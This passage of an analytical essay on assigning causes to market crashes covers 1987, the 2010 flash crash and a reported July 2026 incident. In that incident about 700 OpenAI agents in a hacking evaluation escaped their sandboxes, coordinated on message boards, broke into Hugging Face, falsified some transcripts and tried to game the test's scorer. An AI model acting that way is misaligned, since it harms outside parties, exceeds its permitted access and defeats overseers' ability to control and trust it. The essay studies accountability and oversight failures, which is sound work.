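| 22 October 1987, futures | George Soros, according to the press | 22 | 6.3 |
| January 2008, Europe | Société Générale, a French bank | 9.4 | 10.8 |
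| 6 May 2010, futures | One fund manager | 5.1 | 0.6 |

These predictions are much closer than the conventional ones, all of which are below 1.5 per cent. They still overstate the 1929 fall and understate the 1987 fall, each by a factor of nearly two. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that prices held up better in 1929 because the selling was slower and money was divided among many separate pools, each trading a single stock. They calculate that splitting one market into 125 equal ones would reduce the impact to a fifth. That may be right, but the predicted impact then depends heavily on where the user draws the boundary of a market, and the theory has no rule for drawing it.

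The crash also fits their statistics poorly. If bets followed the pattern of the orders they studied, one as large as the insurers' sales would occur about once in 600 years. They conclude that very large bets must be more common than this pattern implies.

### What "about half" means

In an earlier draft, Kyle and Obizhaeva describe the predicted fall as "about half as large" as the actual one. This ratio compares a model's prediction with a price change, and is not a measurement of how much of the crash portfolio insurance caused. It also depends on which price change is used. The prediction is 42 per cent of the 40 per cent fall in futures, 52 per cent of the Dow's fall to its low, and 63 per cent of the Dow's loss by Tuesday's close. Some of the sales in the calculation took place on Tuesday afternoon, after the low, so they cannot have helped to cause it.

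The share is smaller for 19 October alone. Putting that day's $5.8 billion of sales into the formula gives a fall of about 7.4 per cent, a third of the Dow's loss. This is close to the seven-percentage-point gap that Blume and colleagues found that day between stocks in the S&P 500 and other stocks. Because the two estimates come from entirely different evidence, their agreement makes an effect of roughly that size more believable. The agreement may still be partly a coincidence, since the gap is only a rough measure of the insurers' effect.

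The formula explains about half of the crash. If the insurers' sales lowered prices by 16.77 per cent, other causes must have lowered them by a further 18 per cent to produce the total fall of 32 per cent. Kyle and Obizhaeva mention the news of 14 October and the broken links between New York and Chicago, but their formula doesn't measure the effect of either. They nevertheless write that the similarity between the predicted and actual falls fits the hypothesis that portfolio insurers played a "dominant role", though the numbers more clearly support a large one.

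Nor does the prediction answer the but-for question, because the formula leaves out the traders who sold in anticipation of the insurers' sales.

### The inventors and their critics

Before the crash, the two sides agreed on how much portfolio insurers were likely to sell but disagreed about the effect. John Phelan, the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, had popularised the term "market meltdown" for a spiral of insurance sales. In July 1987, Leland told a House committee that a 100-point fall in the Dow, then about 4 per cent, might require $4 billion of such sales over two or three days. He meant this to be reassuring, since the sales would be only 3 or 4 per cent of trading in stocks and derivatives. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, sales of $4 billion would have lowered prices by almost another 4 per cent, which would have required nearly the same amount of selling again. During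 the crash, insurers sold much less for each 1 per cent fall in the market than Leland's estimate implied.

Donald MacKenzie's histories treat this dispute as part of the larger question of whether financial theories change the markets they describe. *The Big Bad Wolf and the Rational Market* (2004) uses portfolio insurance and the crash as a test case. *Counterperformativity*, which MacKenzie later wrote with Bamford, uses the crash as its main example of how using a model can undermine the model's assumptions. The option formula behind portfolio insurance assumes that prices move smoothly and that the user's own trades do not affect them. One fund can safely assume this, but if many funds sell by the same formula, their trades may cause the jumps that the formula rules out.

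This explains how intelligent people could sell the strategy in good faith and still be wrong about its effects, but not how much of the crash the strategy caused. A sudden fall breaks the formula's assumptions whether it is caused by insurers' selling, bad news or panic, so the failure of portfolio insurance on 19 October is not by itself evidence that it caused the fall.

The main estimates came from people with a stake in the answer. Leland and Rubinstein had a product to defend, and Kyle's work supports the conclusions of an inquiry he had served on. Their methods therefore deserve checking, especially the use of elasticities from single stocks on one side and the linear formula on the other. But self-interest doesn't explain everything they wrote. Leland published a model in which a little portfolio insurance could cause a crash, although its suggested remedy, telling the market about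 the sales, would have let his firm stay in business. Rubinstein also moved some way from the standard model. In *Rational Markets* (2000), he still argued that prices behave as if all investors were rational, but he now said that a realistic definition of rationality had to allow for investors' uncertainty about one another.

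## The 2010 flash crash: one selling algorithm and several explanations

Kyle and Obizhaeva tested their formula on five sudden falls. It did worst on the fall of 6 May 2010, predicting a drop of 0.61 per cent when index futures fell 5.12 per cent. That afternoon American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. The calculation was based on an order from Waddell & Reed, a mutual-fund company in Kansas, which had used a computer program to sell $4.1 billion of index futures. American regulators put that order at the centre of their explanation of what became known as the flash crash. Five years later they also accused a man who traded from his home in west London of contributing to it.

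### Half an hour in the E-mini

Waddell & Reed sold E-mini futures contracts. Each contract is worth 50 dollars times the S&P 500 and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. An investor could make nearly the same bet in the stock market with SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the same index.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the joint report by the two regulators' staffs, published at the end of September. Worry about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow down about 2.5 per cent by 2:30 p.m. Standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

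| Eastern time | Events in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling 75,000 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7 per cent, and standing buy orders shrink to about $58 million |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling, with prices rising fast |
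| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

Individual stocks had a second crisis just as the futures began to recover. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move, and some then withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price were filled against "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent that nobody expected to trade on. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its worst and closed down 348.

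### A rule that followed volume

The regulators did not name a main cause at first. Their staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash. According to Compliance Week, the staffs had six working hypotheses and no evidence of a typing error, computer hacking or terrorism.

By September investigators had settled on the large sell order, and the way the program carried it out, as their explanation. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The firm had sold on this scale once in the preceding year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

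High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and hold positions only briefly, probably bought the first of these contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. With few other buyers, they began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. In the worst fifteen seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but their net holding grew by only about 200.

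This trading mattered because the program's selling rate was tied to volume, which served as a measure of how much the market could absorb. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 9 per cent of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth until 40,000 trade, the program sells 3,600, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. This loop grows without limit only if each contract the program sells leads to more than eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, since 9 per cent of eleven is about one. If each leads to five, the loop raises the speed of the program's selling by about four-fifths. The staffs' summary gives no estimate of how much trading each sale led to.

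Their figures allow a rough but-for test. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold just over 80,000 contracts net and long-term buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of 30,000. The program sold about 35,000 of the 80,000, so the gap disappears without it. But removing two-thirds of the roughly 45,000 contracts sold by other long-term sellers would also close the gap. The calculation also assumes that everyone else would have traded the same amounts in a calmer market.

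The program sold its other 40,000 contracts after the five-second pause. It followed the same rule as before but sold about 7,000 contracts a minute, up from about 2,600 before the pause. Prices continued to recover despite the faster selling, so the order's effect on prices depended heavily on how many people were willing to buy. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, allowed for this when he wrote that there was "no one culprit", but in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) he also described the order as the moment when nervous markets "went into shock".

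CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the attention on the order. It said that the seller had been protecting a $75 billion portfolio by legitimate means, that the market was falling before the order began, and that the order was only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and under 9 per cent of volume while it lasted. The point about the earlier decline is fair, but the percentages are less persuasive. The order lasted twenty minutes, so a daily total is a poor comparison, and the program was designed to stay near 9 per cent of volume. Much of that volume was also the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The order accounted for over 40 per cent of net selling by long-term investors before the pause.

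After the London trader's arrest in 2015, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That claim is hard to reconcile with a joint report that placed the first of its two crises in E-mini futures.

### High-frequency traders: starting a fall and speeding it up

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used CFTC records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. The joint report drew partly on early work by the same four economists, so the paper's agreement with the regulators is not independent confirmation.

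The economists sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how each had traded. They defined intermediaries as accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held only small positions relative to their trading. They classed the sixteen most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Both groups were based on trading in the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on the day of the crash stayed in its group.

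In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the market makers never more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000. The economists also compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. The relationship was much the same during the fall as on the previous three days for high-frequency traders, but it changed for market makers.

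The finding on high-frequency traders is evidence that they did not suddenly change how they traded, but their usual behaviour could still do harm. From 3 to 5 May, they made 34 per cent of the sales in which the seller accepted a standing bid. Their share of such sales was 55 per cent just before the best bid dropped and only 15 per cent just after. They were selling to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders could. On a calm day this moves prices a fraction of a second early, but when prices are already falling and buyers are scarce, it can speed up the fall.

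In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by amplifying the decline. The evidence that they did not trigger the decline is stronger, since they were net buyers when the large order began. Showing that they made it worse requires an estimate of how far prices would have dropped without them. The 2017 version is more careful and draws no causal conclusion from comparing holdings and prices, because each affects the other. The economists could not measure the cost that these traders imposed on market makers, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results came out.

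### Prices that came apart

A different group absorbed most of the excess selling by long-term investors. This group probably included many arbitrageurs, who were buying E-minis and selling stocks. If they stopped, a seller in Chicago would lose access to buyers in the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue in another article called *The Flash Crash* that this happened. Menkveld (2017) writes in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that a large seller then "only meets local buyers".

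Their evidence is that prices for the same thing, which normally agree across exchanges, began to differ by unusual amounts shortly before the steepest falls. They found this in the E-mini and SPY, and in the 31 index stocks that crashed most heavily. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Madhavan (2012) likewise found in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* that the splitting of trade among many venues helps explain the extreme price movements.

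On this account the large seller was partly a victim. It sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, when E-minis were at one point more than 1 per cent cheaper than SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2 to 6 per cent of the value of the order. They got the order's records from Waddell & Reed, which had an obvious interest in the result. The records also showed that half the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available. This disproved a claim by Nanex, a data company, that the program never accepted standing bids and only waited for buyers to come to it.

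The breakdown came too late to have started the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen date it to about 2:44:27, more than three minutes after the E-mini began to fall steeply and one minute before the pause. That timing fits the final plunge much better. They call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, since fast-falling prices can also cause arbitrageurs to stop.

In a third study, *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin looked for a technical failure between the two markets. Grundfest is the former SEC commissioner who had objected to blaming program trading for the 1987 crash. The three matched price changes in Chicago with new and cancelled orders for SPY on Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey. SPY orders kept responding within seven or eight milliseconds until the pause, so signals were getting through when arbitrage failed. They suggest that arbitrageurs had run into limits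 on how large a position they could hold.

Their results also cast doubt on the view, held by both the regulators and the exchange, that the pause ended the fall. The link between Chicago prices and SPY orders disappeared after the pause and did not return until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes during the recovery, SPY traded above the E-mini, at times by five index points or more. Reports of SPY trades had been arriving increasingly late since about the start of the crash, and prices recovered soon after the system began to label them as delayed. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the delay had frightened traders away or was only a result of heavy trading. The regulators' staffs did not think that delayed data was the main cause.

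### Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader from Hounslow, at the request of the American government. The charges concerned spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes his main program, which typically placed five large sell orders at different prices above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so that they were unlikely to be filled. Sarao switched it on about 14 times on 6 May 2010, generating about 85 orders. While it was running, these orders made up on average more than a fifth of the E-mini contracts visibly on offer. Over about five years, this and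 three other techniques earned him at least $12.9 million.

In the criminal case, he admitted that without his false orders, other people would not have traded at the prices or times they did. That is a but-for test applied to individual trades. The facts he admitted do not include a claim that the crash would not have happened without him. The spoofing count concerns orders he placed on 10 March 2014, while the fraud count covers the whole scheme, including the day of the crash.

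The CFTC's civil complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, went further and alleged that Sarao's activity had "directly contributed" to the fall. The CFTC (2016) announced a proposed settlement in which Sarao admitted the complaint's allegations and agreed that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. His admissions are good evidence of what he did and intended, but poor evidence of how much he moved the market, because he knew no better than anyone else why thousands of other traders sold.

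Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure Sarao's effect on prices. Using data from 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011, they compared the imbalance between sell and buy orders with the price change over the next five seconds. Adding sell orders for 2,400 contracts, at the distances from the best price that Sarao preferred, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of 1 per cent. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. A second method, which followed the effect for about two minutes, put it at no more than about 0.02 basis points. The government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, had reported that such imbalances significantly affected prices. Aldrich and colleagues say their closest comparison gave an effect of similar size to his, but not a statistically significant one.

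An average over 34 days may be a poor guide to the half hour before the crash, the most unusual in that period. Visible sell orders outnumbered buy orders by far more than usual, mostly at prices some way from the best offer, where Sarao's orders were. If some firms' programs watched for this imbalance and withdrew, he could have helped drive away buyers without measurably moving the price within five seconds. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can rule this out afterwards. They still think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and argue that even if he did, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

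He had run the same program on 4 and 5 May without causing a crash. If that cleared him, it would also clear Waddell & Reed, which had sold on a similar scale before without causing one. The earlier trading shows only that neither kind of order was enough by itself to cause a crash.

Spoofing can be criminal and profitable without having much effect on prices. The smallest price change in the E-mini is worth $12.50 a contract, so a trader who gains that much on 2,000 contracts makes $25,000. As far as the evidence shows, Waddell & Reed's order was lawful, and it probably did far more to lower prices than Sarao's deception. A court can punish the deception without deciding how much of the crash it explains. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that Sarao received a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his help in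 catching other traders. The judge nevertheless spoke of how serious the events of 6 May had been, and BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* noted that Sarao's contribution to the crash was still debated.

### Better records than in 1987

In 1987 investigators could not trace about a fifth of futures sales, and many of the recorded times were for orders rather than trades. In 2010 economists had records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade and listed the trades in the correct order, timed to the second. These records removed most of the disagreement about who had sold what.

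The trading data did not produce agreement about causes, partly because a list of trades leaves out orders that nobody filled. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore could not have found Sarao's cancelled orders in their data. Aldrich and colleagues had the orders, timed to the millisecond, but not the instructions inside other firms' programs. They could see that a firm had stopped buying, but not what it would have done if Sarao or Waddell & Reed had stayed out of the market.

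Records for stocks were worse, because trading was spread over many venues. The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks each order from the customer through every broker and exchange until it is completed or cancelled. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and brokers began reporting in 2020. The database covers stocks and options but not index futures, so an investigator of a similar crash would still have to combine it with futures records from Chicago.

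### Which order came first

The regulators' account starts at 2:32 with the large order, much as the 1987 task force started with the news of 14 October. The starting point affects who appears responsible. An account that starts in the morning begins with Greece, one that starts soon after two o'clock begins with the growing pile of sell orders to which Sarao contributed, and one that starts at 2:41 begins with the high-frequency traders.

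Starting the account at 2:32 makes sense because the sell order placed then produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. But the steep fall began nine minutes later. The regulators say it was delayed because other traders absorbed the early sales until they reached their limits. That is plausible, and if it is right, those limits were as much a part of the cause as the order.

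### The rule and the person who chose it

In 1987 people placed the portfolio insurers' orders and often held back, whereas in 2010 Waddell & Reed's program sold without regard to price until its order was complete. Most of the fall took less than five minutes, which left little time for anyone to notice and intervene.

Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, called the order an inopportune trade that "could have happened to anyone", but also questioned the use of a "fire-and-forget algorithm" for a sale of that size. The second point is stronger, because the program did what its user had told it to do, and the firm had previously sold a similar amount using methods that took price and time into account. If anyone was at fault for the speed of the sale, it was whoever chose a rule without a price limit for a market that was already short of buyers. The firm could have seen the risk of getting a bad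 price without foreseeing a crash, and it bore part of the cost itself.

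## The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents: who or what was responsible

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took part in a break-in to another company's systems. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. Unlike Waddell & Reed's program, these agents were doing something nobody had told them to do.

### The evaluation and the break-in

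OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents, but the isolation failed. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

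| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training runs, agents start leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, and some reach the internet |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the service, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and posts them |
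| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and hundreds join in |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19 to 21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it says so publicly |

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. According to Cyber Daily, Hugging Face wrote at the time that the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting".

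Nobody disputes that the agents were OpenAI's. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored externally. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its separate investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### What the investigators could see

Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour by agreement with OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July. The seven agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether the evaluation had contributed to their behaviour, but not how the behaviour arose in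 training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI could also remove anything it had not made public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing. They admit that some drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted much more openness and asked for the details to be shared with others in the industry for study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

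The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each listing an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Nobody investigating the crashes of 1987 or 2010 had a written reason for each trade.

The investigators did not have most of this at first. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked this set by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They could trace three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set.

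### Counting 1,200 and 700

For the third visit, OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location and found it in 1,196, hence the figure of about 1,200 agents. The investigators then repeated their check with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent, but could not trace the last one. The count of agents that used this board is therefore reliable, though the agents also had smaller channels elsewhere.

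The figure of 700 is less certain. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read all the transcripts and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly to support the attack, such as looking online for credentials. An agent that only searched for a password therefore counts the same as one that took over a server. The investigators give no error rate for this count, and in another search the model missed evidence that they knew was there. OpenAI's own report gave no number of agents, but the company told reporters that 700 was accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). This is weak confirmation because both counts would rest on the same transcripts.

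The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts because three people could not read more than a thousand of them, many of them millions of words long, in six days. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

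Some agents had also falsified their own records, so that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, showed something other than what the agent had run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better tampering might have left no trace. In 1987 firms could not rewrite the exchange's tapes, although they could mislabel their trades in a survey.

### Why the agents joined

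In this section, an agent "believed" or "wanted" something if it wrote so in its reasoning and acted accordingly. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and list every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or getting access to it | 97 |
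| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also assigned each agent a main motive, choosing the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want the record of an earlier attempt to copy it, or to see how the scorer had treated it.

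The labels alone only weakly support the claim that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring. It is much stronger given that the agents could already produce the answers and needed a way to get them accepted. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would reject a flag unless the agent had used the intended weakness. Many had also decided that their own task was impossible.

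OpenAI's technical report places more emphasis on the theft of solutions. In its shorter account, OpenAI agrees with the investigators that agents kept going long after they had their flags because they were worried about the scorer. The claim that the agents wanted to pass the test by cheating is well supported, but the 60 to 30 split is not.

The agents' reasoning was written at the time, so it is better evidence of motive than the answers investors gave Shiller after the 1987 crash. The agents also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and a search found no agent planning to falsify it. But a model can write down one reason for an action while something else in its training produces the action. The text also can't show what an agent would have done without the reason it wrote down.

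### The first agents

As with the 1987 crash, the result of the but-for test depends on which outcome it is applied to. One agent using a stolen password is a much smaller event than hundreds of agents spending two days inside Hugging Face's systems, and the two may have different causes.

An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board late on 8 July. If it hadn't, another agent would almost certainly have started one, since other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier and agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May.

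It does not settle the case of the agent called 38148c, which found the credentials on 10 July and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers the next morning. Other agents soon repeated the method, but following posted instructions is far easier than discovering it. Another agent found a separate weakness later that day, so without 38148c the attack might only have been delayed. Even a delay could have mattered a great deal, because a large fraction of the agents suddenly stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

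All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were among the agents that stopped, and activity on the board then fell sharply. This drop does not show that the attack depended on them, because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment that activity would have fallen anyway.

### The message board

Before an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the effort. Within hours of the news, over 90 per cent were. Most of the 700 could not have joined an attack they had not heard about, so the board clearly amplified it. An attack on this scale would not have happened without the board or a similar channel.

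In a lesser case of misconduct on 13 May, an agent in a training run with internet access used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, apparently without help from other agents.

OpenAI's rebuild of the shared service on 6 July removed the existing board, but agents had new ones within about two days, so deleting messages was not enough. Cutting off every shared channel would probably have worked, but nobody tried it before the attack.

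### Copies of one model

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model facing similar problems tend to produce similar ideas. For example, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board, and agents often understood terse messages that should have made no sense without more context.

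About 700 agents took part, so the break-in was heavily overdetermined, and a but-for test applied to each agent would clear nearly all of them. Repeating the evaluation with a different model, or a mixture of models, would be more useful, but nobody has done this. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which suggests that the behaviour was not peculiar to one model, but both models came from the same developer.

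OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model. During that run, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and some had earned rewards by doing so. This is a plausible origin for the behaviour, though OpenAI says only that it "may have contributed". Copies of a model also do not always act alike. A few agents, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't", read the board and refused to take part.

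### The design of the evaluation

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. (ExploitGym's creators put the impossible share higher, at 30 to 40 per cent. Both figures can be right, because a model can sometimes get the flag without using the intended weakness.)

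This is the strongest statistical evidence for any of the candidate causes. The tasks were unsolved before the agents used the board, so the board cannot have made them so. But an unsolved task was not enough by itself to lead an agent to the board. If OpenAI had spread the tasks evenly over 20,000 agents, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use it.

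On 8 May, an agent also tried to get out of its sandbox during a task that did not involve hacking. It was trying to finish a spreadsheet but could not open the files that the task referred to.

The agents' main worry was mistaken. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out. If the agents had known this, most would have had little reason to target Hugging Face. This may be the most informative but-for claim about the incident, though it depends on the investigators having read the agents' motive correctly.

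### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI ran the evaluation without several of the protections in its commercial products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It later tested how often a model working on ExploitGym would compromise systems outside its task. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in OpenAI's products could reduce that rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

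This is the only published experiment on a candidate cause, and the effect is large. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary and does not say which model it tested. A lower rate also does not guarantee a different outcome, because a hundredth of 700 is still seven, and a handful of agents made most of the discoveries that the others used.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company already used such monitoring on other work but had not extended it to these evaluations. That alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. In late May, another team had noticed agents exchanging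 messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

This break-in would almost certainly not have happened if OpenAI had not resumed the evaluations on 7 July. That proves little, because the same is true of OpenAI's decision to develop the models at all. The decision to resume is open to criticism because of the earlier warnings. Almost everything known about OpenAI's part comes from OpenAI, since the outside investigators had agreed not to assess safeguards. Its admissions are more credible than its description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", because the admissions go against its interests.

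Other people's mistakes also helped the agents. Some Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed online, and a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left a program open to the public. The magazine Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used that program as a base, which Hugging Face called an "attack launchpad". The agents found 14 exposed credentials in one place, so the break-in probably did not depend on any one user's carelessness.

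### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance under state law, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he regards the attack as "entirely foreseeable".

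OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

The court can decide much of this without knowing which cause mattered most. The deception claim is about what OpenAI told the public. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what the company knew by early July, and the best evidence of that is its own account of May and June. Pusateri's reply may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does not show that the attack was unforeseeable, since a problem every lab has identified is a known problem. A ruling against OpenAI would not establish that better safeguards would have stopped the agents.

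### Plans instead of formulas

The 700 copies resemble the many pension funds that followed one kind of formula in 1987, but only to a limited extent. Portfolio insurers affected each other through prices, and none needed to ask another to sell.

OpenAI's agents asked each other for help, assigned tasks, set deadlines and vetoed each other's proposals. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. They recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An option-pricing formula does nothing comparable. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

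These differences make it harder to divide up responsibility. Investigators of the 1987 crash could compare insurers' futures sales in dollars and add them together, but the agents' contributions cannot be added up this way. The agent that posted the credentials did more than hundreds of those that used them, and an agent that only gave orders might never appear in Hugging Face's logs. To find out which agents mattered, researchers would have to rerun the events with some of them removed, which they can do only with much smaller groups.

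## Tests of finding which AI agent caused a failure

Since 2025, researchers have studied failures in much smaller groups of agents. Typically, a few AI agents take turns working on a question and get the answer wrong. The researchers test whether a person or another AI model can find the agent and the step responsible.

Finding the agent that caused a failure is hard even on a small scale, because errors often surface late. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent fetched the right table from the web. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, and counted the film below it instead. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The agent that gave this answer was repeating the earlier mistake. In longer runs, the gap between a mistake and the resulting failure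 can be much larger.

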